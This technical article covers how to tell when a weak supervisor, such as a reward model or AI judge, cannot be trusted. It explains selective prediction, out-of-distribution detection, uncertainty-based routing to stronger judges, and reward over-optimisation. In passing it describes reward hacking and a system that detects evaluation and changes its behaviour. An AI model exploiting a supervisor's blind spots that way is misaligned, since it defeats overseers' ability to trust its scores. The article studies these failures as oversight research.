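# Detecting inputs that a weak supervisor cannot judge reliably

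## Judging whether a supervisor can be trusted on a single input

Developers train and test AI systems using a supervisor, which may be a person or another AI model. The supervisor gives a verdict on an output, such as "correct" or "response A is better". A weak supervisor is less capable at the task than the system it supervises. Its verdicts can still be useful, since checking an answer often takes less skill than producing one. On some inputs, though, they are of little use, and the supervisor may not know which inputs those are.

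A supervisor's competence is its probability of giving the right verdict on inputs of a given kind, and average accuracy does not show how competence varies between kinds. Suppose a supervisor answers yes or no and is right on 90% of a test set. It might be right 90% of the time on every kind of input, or it might be always right on four-fifths of the inputs and no better than a coin toss on the rest, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Sorting the inputs helps only in the second case, where anyone who could recognise the hard fifth could set it aside and keep only inputs that the supervisor judges correctly. A reliability signal is a score for one input, used to predict whether the supervisor's verdict on it is right.

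In practice, the errors of weak supervisors cluster. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained large language models on labels from much smaller ones, and they note that the errors in such labels depend on the input. Such errors are much harder to deal with than random ones, because a model trained on the labels may learn to imitate them.

### Scalable oversight

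Scalable oversight is the study of how a weaker evaluator can supervise a more capable system. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) define the problem as a scarcity of human oversight, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) define it as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills the task requires. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes both problems in current AI agents, which can act faster than a person can review their work and can operate outside the reviewer's expertise. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. No human could reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run.

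Most techniques are meant to strengthen the supervisor. A developer can split a task into pieces small enough to check, or have a second model look for flaws. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a hypothetical contract of several thousand pages in which an AI critic points to a few suspect lines, so a lawyer has to judge only those. Results so far come from limited settings, and *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such a protocol in production.

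Human oversight, even if good, will cost too much to apply to every action of a very capable system, according to the DeepMind paper. Developers are already handing much of the checking to cheaper AI supervisors. These include reward models, which learn from human preferences to score responses during training, and AI judges, which are language models prompted to evaluate another model's output. Both will typically be weaker than the system they oversee, so the paper proposes that they recognise the limits of their knowledge and seek guidance beyond them. A trained system will mostly behave well in situations that were common in its training, so a judge is most needed in rare or new situations, where it has the least to base a judgement on.

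### Accepting a verdict or abstaining

Letting a classifier decline to answer goes back to work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings and looked for the optimum system under those weights. He later derived a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The resulting rule is to estimate, for each input, the expected loss from keeping the answer, and to reject the answer when that loss exceeds the loss from rejecting it. If a wrong verdict costs £100 and a second opinion costs £20, this means keeping every verdict with less than a 20% chance of being wrong.

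Such costs are often hard to state. (What is the price of an autopilot that disengages without need?) Later work on selective classification, also called selective prediction, therefore describes a supervisor by two quantities. The acceptance rate is the share of inputs on which one keeps the verdict; papers in this field call it "coverage". The selective risk is the error rate among the accepted verdicts only. If *g*(*x*) is 1 for an accepted input and 0 for a rejected one, and *ℓ*(*x*) is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one, then

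$$\text{acceptance rate} = \mathbb{E}[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(x)\,g(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[g(x)]}$$

One can cap the selective risk and accept as many inputs as the cap allows, or fix the acceptance rate and minimize the risk. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that both versions lead to the same strategy as Chow's rule with explicit penalties. All three accept every input whose expected loss is below a threshold, and they differ only in where the threshold is set.

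For the supervisor that tosses a coin on a fifth of its inputs, an ideal signal accepts the other four-fifths at zero selective risk. Raising the acceptance rate to 90% admits half of the hard inputs. The supervisor misjudges half of those, so the selective risk rises to 0.05/0.9, or about 5.6%. At full acceptance, the risk equals the supervisor's overall error rate of 10%. With an uninformative signal, the risk is 10% at every acceptance rate.

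Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, measured how the error rate fell as a network accepted fewer images. The network sorted small photographs into ten categories with 93.5% accuracy, and its highest class score served as the reliability signal. When they accepted 96% of the test images, 4.9% of the accepted answers were wrong; at 85% the error fell to 1.5%, and at 79% to 0.9%. The error also depended heavily on the choice of signal. On ImageNet, a larger and harder collection of photographs, the same signal left 10% errors at an acceptance rate of 60%. Another signal measured how much the network's answer varied when the researchers randomly switched off some of its units, and it left more than 20% errors at that rate. The method chose the acceptance threshold so that the error rate would stay within a set limit with high probability. Researchers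 have since applied this kind of statistical guarantee to AI judges.

### Ranking and calibration

Selective prediction needs a signal that ranks wrong verdicts as less reliable than right ones. The usual measure is the error-detection AUROC, the probability that the signal ranks a randomly chosen wrong verdict below a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

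Calibration is separate from the ability to tell correct verdicts from errors. A supervisor is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that verdicts it gives at 80% are right 80% of the time. An AI judge that attaches 80% to every verdict and is right on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to flag errors because every verdict has the same score, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. A judge that states 99% whenever it is right and 98% whenever it is wrong is far too confident in its errors, but a threshold between the two figures catches every error.

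Repairing a supervisor's calibration often does little to show which of its judgments to trust. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point out in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that the usual repair only rescales the finished scores. If the rescaling preserves their order, the same inputs pass at any given acceptance rate and the selective risk doesn't change. In their tests on image classifiers, temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a constant, brought the stated probabilities closer to the observed frequencies but left the shortfall from an ideal ranking largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the shortfall most, because averaging can change how the images are ranked. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in the survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, describe a similar problem in language models, whose confidence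 scores can match average accuracy well but do poorly at separating right from wrong solutions to the same question.

Someone who accepts a fixed fraction of inputs only needs to rank them by probability of error. Calibration still matters when applying Chow's rule, which compares that probability with the penalty for abstaining.

The order can also become less reliable when the inputs change. Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on progressively corrupted photographs and on medical images from a hospital system not represented in the training data. The larger the change, the further the results fell below the ideal, until abstaining no longer separated easy inputs from hard ones. A threshold tuned on past inputs therefore gives little assurance about new ones. In AI supervision, the new inputs may also come from an adversary. The DeepMind paper warns that a system may detect that a judge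 is evaluating it and change its behaviour.

### What a reliability signal measures

Nobody can observe whether a verdict is wrong at the moment of decision, so a signal has to measure something that correlates with error. Researchers have tried three families of signals.

Density and distance signals measure how much an input resembles known data. A common method computes the distance between a network's internal representation of the input and its representations of the training examples. A large distance suggests that the input is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning it comes from a different distribution than the data used to train or test the supervisor. This method can fail because the representation may contain only the information the network used for its own task. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network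 on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs. The network represented the dogs similarly to cats, and a distance score separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

Data coverage is how well the known data as a whole represent the inputs that the supervisor must now judge. An input may lie close to one labelled example and still belong to a region with too few labels to estimate the supervisor's competence there. If a supervisor was right on 900 of 1,000 test inputs, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 88% to 92%. If only ten of those inputs were of the same kind as the current one, and the supervisor was right on nine of them, the interval for its accuracy on that kind of input is about 56% to nearly 100%.

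Collecting examples of the missing kinds is the obvious remedy, but it is limited by what the collector can foresee. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as samples of "anything else". The network then correctly classified bottles and cans as outsiders, but failed on hamsters, which have more in common with the known classes than with cups.

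Uncertainty signals measure how unsure the supervisor is, using its stated probability, the spread of its scores over the possible answers, or the disagreement among repeated runs. Their advantage is that they concern the verdict itself, and *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) found that wrong answers tend to get lower probabilities than right ones. But the same paper also reports that a classifier of handwritten digits, when given random noise, returned a digit with 91% confidence. The problem persists in larger networks. When Li and colleagues set the threshold for 14 image models so that 95% of familiar images passed, on average more than 60% of unfamiliar images passed too.

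Li and colleagues also object that uncertainty rises on familiar images with several plausible labels, such as a photograph of many objects. This is a problem for detecting foreign data, but it can help someone who wants to know which verdicts to distrust, since errors are likely on ambiguous images.

### Familiar inputs and competent supervisors

Those two aims are easy to confuse. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* (2022) objects that many methods are presented as detecting a classifier's errors but are tested only on detecting a shift in the data. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) explains that a classifier can be right on an unfamiliar input and wrong on a familiar one. A supervisor can likewise be right or wrong on either kind of input, which gives four situations.

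| | Competent supervisor | Incompetent supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | An AI judge checks a short sum of a kind that fills its test set. | A reward model compares two ordinary summaries and prefers the worse one because it is longer. |
| **Unfamiliar input** | The AI judge checks a sum in a notation absent from its test set and still gets it right. | A human reviewer has to approve a million lines of code unlike any that people write. |

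A signal that measured only familiarity would reject the sum in the strange notation, even though the supervisor's verdict on it is good. It would also make the more dangerous mistake of accepting the verdict on the two summaries. The DeepMind paper lists a preference for length among the documented biases of reward models, and even a better measure of distance would not expose this bias, because the summaries are close to the training data.

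### What can follow detection

The right response to an uncertain judgment depends partly on the source of the uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the supervisor's ignorance, and more labels or evidence can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the item itself, as when experts really disagree about the quality of an essay, and more labels do not reduce it. A standard formula can estimate how much of a model's total uncertainty is of each kind.

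A supervisor that lacks the knowledge to judge an input has reason to escalate it to a stronger or costlier evaluator. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) describes systems that leave straightforward cases to cheap models and reserve expensive judges or human reviewers for uncertain ones. The DeepMind paper proposes a longer cascade, which starts with a filter that misses little but raises many false alarms, then uses progressively more precise judges. A supervisor can also gather evidence before it decides. Zhang and colleagues describe AI agents that respond to their own uncertainty by running a search or asking the user a clarifying question.

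Where neither is possible, the supervisor can abstain. In training, the developer can drop the label. Ansh, in a post on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, suggests training a reward model only on comparisons where the human rater was confident. *Calibrating LLM Judges* describes a milder variant that keeps the uncertain labels but gives them less weight. The dropped labels belong mostly to hard inputs, however, so the model must extend what it learned on easy inputs to hard ones on which it received no supervision. Burns and colleagues call this easy-to-hard generalisation.

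Escalation requires a better evaluator. A general practitioner can refer a patient to a specialist, but when a system is more capable than every available expert, the last human in the chain has no one better to consult. The DeepMind paper therefore calls for calibrating a judge's uncertainty against "the most reliable oversight signal available", which can itself be wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists reliable oversight in the presence of systematic human error as a research frontier. When no evaluator can judge an input, even a perfect reliability signal can't provide a verdict, but it does give the developer grounds to abstain or to look for evidence that would make the input easier to judge.

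## A reward model that measures distance from its training data

A reward model takes little compute to run because it reads a response and outputs a single number. But it learns from a limited set of human comparisons and often fails on responses unlike the ones in that set. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu et al., 2025) cites a leading reward model that chose the better of two responses only 46.6% of the time on the hard part of RM-Bench, a benchmark of subtle errors and misleading style. Random guessing would score 50%. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before answering, scored 78.9% as a judge, but such a judge can take many times as long per comparison. The paper uses a reward model for comparisons that resemble its training data and a judge for the rest.

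### Why the model scores pairs

Most reward models give each response its own score. Developers usually fit them with the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers response *y*₁ to response *y*₂ for the prompt *x*:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here *r* is the score. Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt does not change the predicted preferences, so the training data cannot determine that constant.

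This makes disagreement between reward models hard to interpret. Suppose one model scores two responses 3 and 1, and another scores them 13 and 11. Both give the first response an 88% chance of being preferred. But their scores for each response differ by ten points, so someone who used that difference to judge reliability would wrongly conclude that the models lacked the data to judge. Xu and colleagues therefore train a model that reads the prompt and both responses together and outputs one number, the logit (log-odds) that the first response is better. The preference probability determines the logit, so there is no free constant.

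Models that score single responses can also be repaired. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, uses a training penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. In the example, both models would then give scores near 1 and −1, and the misleading spread would disappear. *RewardUQ* describes this step as crucial but often overlooked by practitioners. Scoring pairs is therefore one of several solutions, but it requires 12 ordered comparisons for four responses to a prompt, instead of four scores.

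### From training data to an uncertainty score

Xu and colleagues attach an approximate Gaussian process to the end of a language model. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives a prediction and a variance at every point, and the variance grows with distance from the data.

The language model first turns the prompt and the two responses into a vector *h* of 4,096 numbers. Distances between such vectors are informative only if the network keeps unlike inputs apart. Spectral normalisation helps by capping how much a layer's weights can stretch any vector. In a block that adds its result to its input, a low enough cap prevents the result from cancelling the difference between two inputs. Xu and colleagues capped only the linear layer in the last block, so the earlier blocks can still map unlike inputs to nearby vectors.

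The Gaussian-process layer then computes *D* = 4,096 random features and a logit *g*:

$$\phi(h) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{D}}\,\cos(Wh + b), \qquad g = \phi(h)^\top \beta$$

Training adjusts *β* and the language model but leaves the random numbers in *W* and *b* fixed. The features express similarity, because the product φ(*h*)ᵀφ(*h*′) is close to 1 when the vectors *h* and *h*′ are near each other and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

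After two passes through the training data, a third pass leaves the weights unchanged and records which directions in feature space the data occupy:

$$\Sigma^{-1} = \tau I + \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(1-q_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top$$

Here *q*ᵢ is the model's predicted probability for training pair *i*, and τ is 0.001. Each training pair adds precision in the direction of its own features. For a new pair, the uncertainty score *u* and the final prediction *p* are

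$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^\top \Sigma\,\phi}, \qquad p = \frac{g}{u}, \qquad \lambda = 10$$

If many training pairs share the new pair's features, φᵀΣφ is close to 0 and *u* is close to 1. With no overlap, φᵀΣφ would be about 1/τ = 1,000 and *u* about 100. On the benchmarks, *u* was above 1.45 for only about 2% of pairs and never above 10, so even the unusual pairs overlapped heavily with the training data in these features.

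Dividing by *u* pulls the predicted preference towards 50%. A logit of 2.0 gives a probability of 88% at *u* = 1 and 80% at *u* = 1.45. The division can't reverse a preference, so the system relies mainly on a threshold on *u*. It keeps the reward model's prediction when *u* is at or below the threshold and calls the judge when *u* is above it.

The human labels don't appear in the formula for Σ and affect it only through the trained weights. Suppose raters gave opposite verdicts on two very similar training pairs. The prediction *q* then stays near 0.5, where *q*(1 − *q*) is largest, so the two pairs lower *u* more than they would if their labels matched. This fits the score's purpose, because Xu and colleagues treat disagreement among raters as aleatoric uncertainty, which shows up in the logit *g*, and expect a judge to add little in such cases. The score *u* therefore measures data coverage,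 and it predicts errors only to the extent that the model errs where its data are sparse.

### What the routing achieved

Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, on 6,766 human comparisons. They tested it on 2,985 comparisons from RewardBench and 11,943 from RM-Bench, with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge. Adding the Gaussian-process layer lowered overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. Since almost any call to a better judge raises accuracy, they compared their router with one that sent the same number of randomly chosen comparisons to the judge.

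| Accuracy (%) | No pairs judged | Most uncertain pairs judged | As many random pairs judged | All pairs judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (42.5% of pairs sent) | 87.3 | 91.6 | 89.1 | 92.3 |
| RM-Bench (44.1% of pairs sent) | 68.0 | 81.9 | 77.1 | 88.1 |
| RM-Bench, hard subset | 44.9 | 65.3 | 59.1 | 78.9 |

On RewardBench, the router achieved 86% of the gain from sending every pair to the judge, compared with 36% for random routing. On RM-Bench, the figures were 69% and 45%. The judge took longer on the uncertain pairs, which suggests that they were harder, but the router still did better than random routing when both took about the same time. On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain 24.1% of pairs took 540 seconds and gave 90.6% accuracy, while sending a random 42.5% took 541 seconds and gave 89.1%.

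The best evidence for the signal comes from RewardBench's ordinary chat questions. The reward model alone was right on 95.8% of these, the judge alone on 95.5%, and the two together on 98.3%. The two models must have erred on different pairs, and *u* sent many of the reward model's errors to the judge.

On RewardBench's safety questions, however, uncertainty routing scored 90.0%, below the 91.6% for random routing. The largest gains were in mathematics and coding, where the judge was far stronger than the reward model. On RM-Bench, routing raised accuracy in mathematics from 59.5% to 83.5%, and the judge alone scored 95.7%. Part of the benefit may therefore come from recognising the topic. Based on the published category scores, sending all mathematics and coding questions to the judge, and no others, would average about 85% on RM-Bench. Xu and colleagues don't report how many calls this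 rule would need, and the only alternative they tested was random routing.

The signal misses errors on the hard subset. Judging every pair there would have added another 13.6 points, all from pairs that the router left to the reward model because their *u* was low. RM-Bench's comparisons are designed to amplify the influence of style, and a reward model that has learned to prefer a certain style, or a certain length, can make errors even on pairs that resemble its training data.

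Xu and colleagues also used the router while training a language model on about 19,000 prompts. The training method needs only the differences between rewards for responses to the same prompt, which a pairwise model can provide. On Arena-Hard, a set of open-ended questions, the trained model's win rate against an older version of GPT-4 was 28.1% without a judge, 29.8% when the judge received the most uncertain 18.3% of comparisons, and 28.5% with random routing at a similar rate. The confidence intervals are about two points either way, so these differences could be noise. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, the length-adjusted win rates were 25.4% without a judge, 26.5% with uncertainty routing and 26.0% with random routing. On MT-Bench, one of the random routers tied with the best uncertainty router.

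### High density in the wrong places

The Gaussian process measures an input's familiarity by its overlap with the training data in a space of learned features. A more direct method, which goes back at least to Bishop (1994), trains a generative model on the known data to estimate the probability density *p*(*x*) of each new input. It treats inputs with low density as foreign, but this fails even in a simple case.

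Suppose familiar inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution in 1,000 dimensions, so each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1. The density is highest at the origin, where it is about *e*⁵⁰⁰ times the density at a typical sample. A sample's squared distance from the origin is the sum of 1,000 squared coordinates that average 1 each, so samples lie about √1000 ≈ 31.6 away, and nearly all of them fall between 29 and 34. Practically none land near the origin, because the chance of landing in a region is density multiplied by volume, and the region around the origin has almost no volume compared with the shell where the samples lie. A detector that uses density to measure familiarity would therefore rate the origin as the most familiar input, even though it is unlike anything in the data.

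Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found the same kind of failure in trained models. They trained a generative model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a more likely image. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the model rated the house numbers more likely by about 3,300 bits per image on average. The result held for three types of generative model, and averaging five separately trained models did not change it. Images of a single colour were rated the most likely of all, at 0.589.

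Their explanation starts from the spread of the data. Let *p* be the model's density, *p*\* the distribution of the training data and *q* that of the foreign data, with the same mean *x*₀ and with covariances Σ_p\* and Σ_q. Expanding log *p* around *x*₀ to second order gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big\{\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\big\}$$

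Near a peak of the density, the curvature ∇² log *p* is negative. If the foreign data also vary less than the training data, the product is positive and the foreign data get the higher likelihood. Images of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but a smaller variance, so they lie inside its distribution. Nalisnick and colleagues showed that, for one simplified type of model, the approximation predicts a higher likelihood for the house numbers whatever the model's learned parameters. They also raised the likelihood of images by making them greyer. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) likewise describes the failure as most likely when the foreign data are simpler than the training data.

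One response is to flag inputs whose likelihood is unusually high or unusually low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, propose testing whether inputs belong to the "typical set", where the log-density is close to its average for the training distribution. In the Gaussian example, this set is the shell at distance 31.6, and the test would reject the origin because its likelihood is too high. The test detected the foreign data in several cases where plain likelihood had failed.

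### Density depends on the choice of coordinates

A better model of the data would not solve the problem either. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, assume that the true density is known exactly and show that it still can't identify the outliers, because density depends on how one describes the inputs. If a reversible function *f* gives every input *x* a new description *f*(*x*), the density changes by the factor with which *f* stretches space around *x*. In one dimension,

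$$p_{\text{new}}(f(x)) = \frac{p_{\text{old}}(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

Suppose the lengths of familiar responses are spread evenly between 1 and 1,000 words. Measured in words, every length has the same density. On a logarithmic scale, the density at 1,000 words is 1,000 times the density at one word. A detector that flags low densities would flag none of these responses on the first scale but the shortest ones on the second.

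Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, a continuous and reversible change of coordinates can give the inputs any ranking by density. Another change can swap the densities of a normal input and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution the same, which also defeats the typicality test. Le Lan and Dinh prove this only for continuous data, but they point to a similar dependence on arbitrary choices in discrete data, such as how to split text into units.

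They suggest comparing two densities. The ratio *p*(*x*)/*p*_BG(*x*), where *p*_BG is a background distribution for anomalous inputs, does not depend on the coordinates, because the stretching factor cancels. But choosing the background distribution requires guessing what the anomalies will look like. Li and colleagues reach the same ratio through Bayes' rule. The probability that *x* is foreign depends on how likely *x* is under the foreign distribution compared with the familiar one, and *p*(*x*) gives only the latter. They also found that a closer fit to the familiar data can make detection worse. When they deliberately degraded a density model of image features, it became steadily better at detecting foreign images.

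The theorem about coordinates concerns densities and does not apply directly to the score *u*, but *u* also depends on a representation. Xu and colleagues measure overlap between feature vectors from one network, and a network trained differently would give the same pairs different vectors. *RewardUQ* tested four other uncertainty methods and found that none was best throughout. Methods that took their features from a fixed language model did much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model, which is evidence that the choice of representation matters.

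### When detection is possible at all

These failures are specific to particular methods, and a better algorithm might avoid them. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask whether such an algorithm can exist. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on familiar data, approaches the best achievable performance as the amount of data grows. The same algorithm must do this for every combination of familiar and foreign distributions in a given class.

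If the class contains all distributions, no algorithm can do this, because familiar and foreign sources can produce the same input. The best decision then depends on how often each source produces that input, and the training data contain no information about the foreign source. Even when the two sources never produce the same input, detection with a standard type of neural network is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

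Narrower classes allow positive results. Fang and colleagues give exact conditions for when detection is learnable in the common case of a limited number of familiar datasets. They conclude that it is learnable for images when the foreign ones differ clearly in both content and style, but they advise against expecting one detector to work everywhere. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) relax the requirement from uniform to non-uniform learnability, which lets the amount of data needed vary from case to case, and several of the negative results become positive.

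The impossibility result matters less for a weak supervisor than it first appears, because when an unfamiliar source produces the same inputs as a familiar one, the supervisor's judgments of those inputs are just as reliable. There is then no need to detect which source they came from.

### Does distance predict error?

Li and colleagues argue that neither distance nor uncertainty establishes whether an input comes from a different distribution. Whether the verdict on that input is wrong is a separate question. To find the limits of distance measures, they trained a classifier on the features of both familiar and foreign images, although a real detector would not have the foreign images in advance. Even with the largest network they tested, this classifier fell more than 5% short of perfect separation on a difficult dataset. Ordinary distance measures did worse because they give weight to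 irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful directions improved one standard measure by over 10 points on average, but the directions that helped with one foreign dataset hurt with others.

Failing to detect foreign data does not always harm a supervisor. Li and colleagues tested a language model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They set a threshold on the model's uncertainty that accepted 95% of familiar examples, but it also accepted over 95% of examples from another dataset, SNLI, so it was useless for detecting foreign data. However, SNLI uses the same three-way task, so the model may well have answered much of it correctly, in which case accepting its answers would be reasonable.

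Another of their objections applies more directly to the Gaussian-process method. Epistemic uncertainty shrinks as a model is trained on more familiar data, and in their experiment with images of airplanes, dogs and trucks, this made foreign images harder to detect. The score *u* shrinks too, because an additional training pair can only lower it when the features are held fixed. Xu and colleagues used 6,766 pairs, whereas the training sets in *RewardUQ* range from about 62,000 to 273,000. A lower *u* is appropriate if more data make the reward model more accurate everywhere, but if the new comparisons repeat an old bias, *u* falls even though the errors remain.

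Defenders of distance as a signal can answer that it often tracks error in practice. Xu and colleagues sorted both benchmarks by *u* and found that accuracy fell as *u* rose. The correlation is too consistent to be chance, although thousands of comparisons would be enough to detect even a weak relationship. Garov and Chaudhuri describe OOD detection in general as working "reasonably well in practice", despite the pessimistic theory. Distance could plausibly work in a reward model because the model's features, unlike raw pixel densities, are shaped by training to predict human preferences. A pair with unusual features therefore probably differs from the training data in ways that matter for the verdict.

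The reply is convincing for Xu and colleagues' use of the score, because a router with a limited budget needs only a signal that finds more errors than chance, and *u* did so on both benchmarks overall. Trusting a verdict because *u* is low is much riskier, since many of the errors on the hard subset had low *u*. The benchmarks also don't test responses from a system trained against this reward model. Such training could teach the system to exploit the model's errors, because it rewards whatever responses the model scores highly.

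## What optimisation does to a reward model's uncertainty estimates

Reinforcement learning adjusts a language model, called the policy, to produce more of the responses that a reward model scores well. Some of these score well only because the reward model overrates them, so errors that were rare at the start become common. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the method's statistical aspects, points out that accurate reward predictions on responses like those in the training data don't guarantee that the optimised policy will behave well, because its responses follow a different distribution.

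When a policy is optimised against a reward model, its score can keep rising while the quality of its responses stalls or falls. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation or reward hacking. The responses may become repetitive, overlong or exaggerated in style. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) trained policies against one reward model and measured quality with a stronger one. The two scores diverged as training progressed, as Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*.

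Uncertainty signals are exposed to the same shift. A fixed test set shows how many of the reward model's errors on that set a signal catches. If a developer subtracts the signal from the reward, training favours responses that the reward model scores highly and that have low estimated uncertainty.

### Rare errors among many samples

The effect is easiest to calculate for best-of-N sampling, which involves no training. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, and the user gets the one that the reward model scores highest. Suppose one response in 1,000 is bad but outscores every good response. A test on 1,000 typical responses would find about one such error. But the user gets a bad response whenever the N samples include at least one of these errors. The chance of that is 1 − 0.999ᴺ, which is 1.6% for 16 samples, 6.2% for 64 and 40% for 512.

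A simple bound limits how much worse this can get. Let *E* be the set of responses that the supervisor misjudges. If *p*_old is the distribution of responses before selection and *p*_new the distribution afterwards, then

$$p_{\text{new}}(E) = \sum_{y \in E} p_{\text{old}}(y)\,\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)} \;\le\; C\,p_{\text{old}}(E), \qquad C = \max_y \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

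Optimisation can multiply the error rate by at most *C*, the largest density ratio. For best-of-N, this ratio is N. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the density of the winner's percentile *u* in the ranking by score as N*u*ᴺ⁻¹, which peaks at N when *u* = 1. In the example, the bound is 512 × 0.1% = 51%, not far above the actual 40%. For a supervisor that misjudges 5% of typical responses, the bound reaches 100% at N = 20 and so guarantees nothing. The bound applies to any supervisor, including a person whose approval the policy has learned to win.

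Only a small part of an ordinary test set is relevant. Under the same density, half of the winners at N = 512 come from the top 0.14% of responses by score, and a test set of 3,000 typical responses contains about four responses in that range.

Ordinary noise in the scores does less damage. If quality and scoring error are independent and follow normal distributions of equal width, half of the winner's lead in score reflects higher quality, and quality keeps improving as N grows. Quality falls only if the highest-scored responses are worse than those just below them. The reward model's scores don't reveal this decline. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) notes that, by those scores, the winner beats a single random sample with probability N/(N + 1), or 99.8% at N = 512, even while the loss in true quality grows with the square root of N.

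Reinforcement learning can optimise much harder than best-of-N. Developers usually restrain it with a KL penalty, which lowers the policy's reward as its probabilities move away from those of the original model. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal policy multiplies the original probability of each response by a factor proportional to *e*^(*r*/β), where *r* is the score. If β is 0.1, one extra point of score multiplies a response's probability relative to the others by about 22,000. Best-of-N would need at least 22,000 samples per prompt to produce a density ratio that large.

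### Subtracting a penalty for unfamiliarity

A common remedy, called pessimism, is to lower a response's score when the reward model is likely to be unreliable on it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) does this by adapting random network distillation, a method that helps a learning agent to explore. In the original method, one network learns to predict the outputs of another, which has fixed random weights, in the situations the agent has already met. The prediction error is large in new situations, and the agent earns a reward for seeking them out. Yu and colleagues turn that reward into a penalty, which they call caution.

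Their target *T* is the internal state of the reward model after its first ten layers. A smaller network *P* learns to reproduce that state on up to 5,000 responses that the policy wrote to training questions, and no one has to label these responses. The adjusted score of response *y* to prompt *x* is

$$r_{\text{caution}}(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2$$

where *r̂* is the reward model's score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing it takes about as long as computing the score.

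Their theoretical analysis explains why the prediction error should be larger on unfamiliar responses. In a simplified network, training on responses that vary only in certain directions leaves the weights for all other directions at their random starting values. The error then grows with the part of a new response that lies in those untrained directions. Under these assumptions, caution closes the relative gap to the best available response as N grows, while plain best-of-N does not. But the proof also assumes that the reward model is exactly right in the familiar directions, which is false if the model has learned to prefer long answers.

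Yu and colleagues tested the method with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but also applied it to the harder MATH-500 problems and to BigBench-Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. The table gives the best accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512.

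| Accuracy (%), best → N = 512 | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

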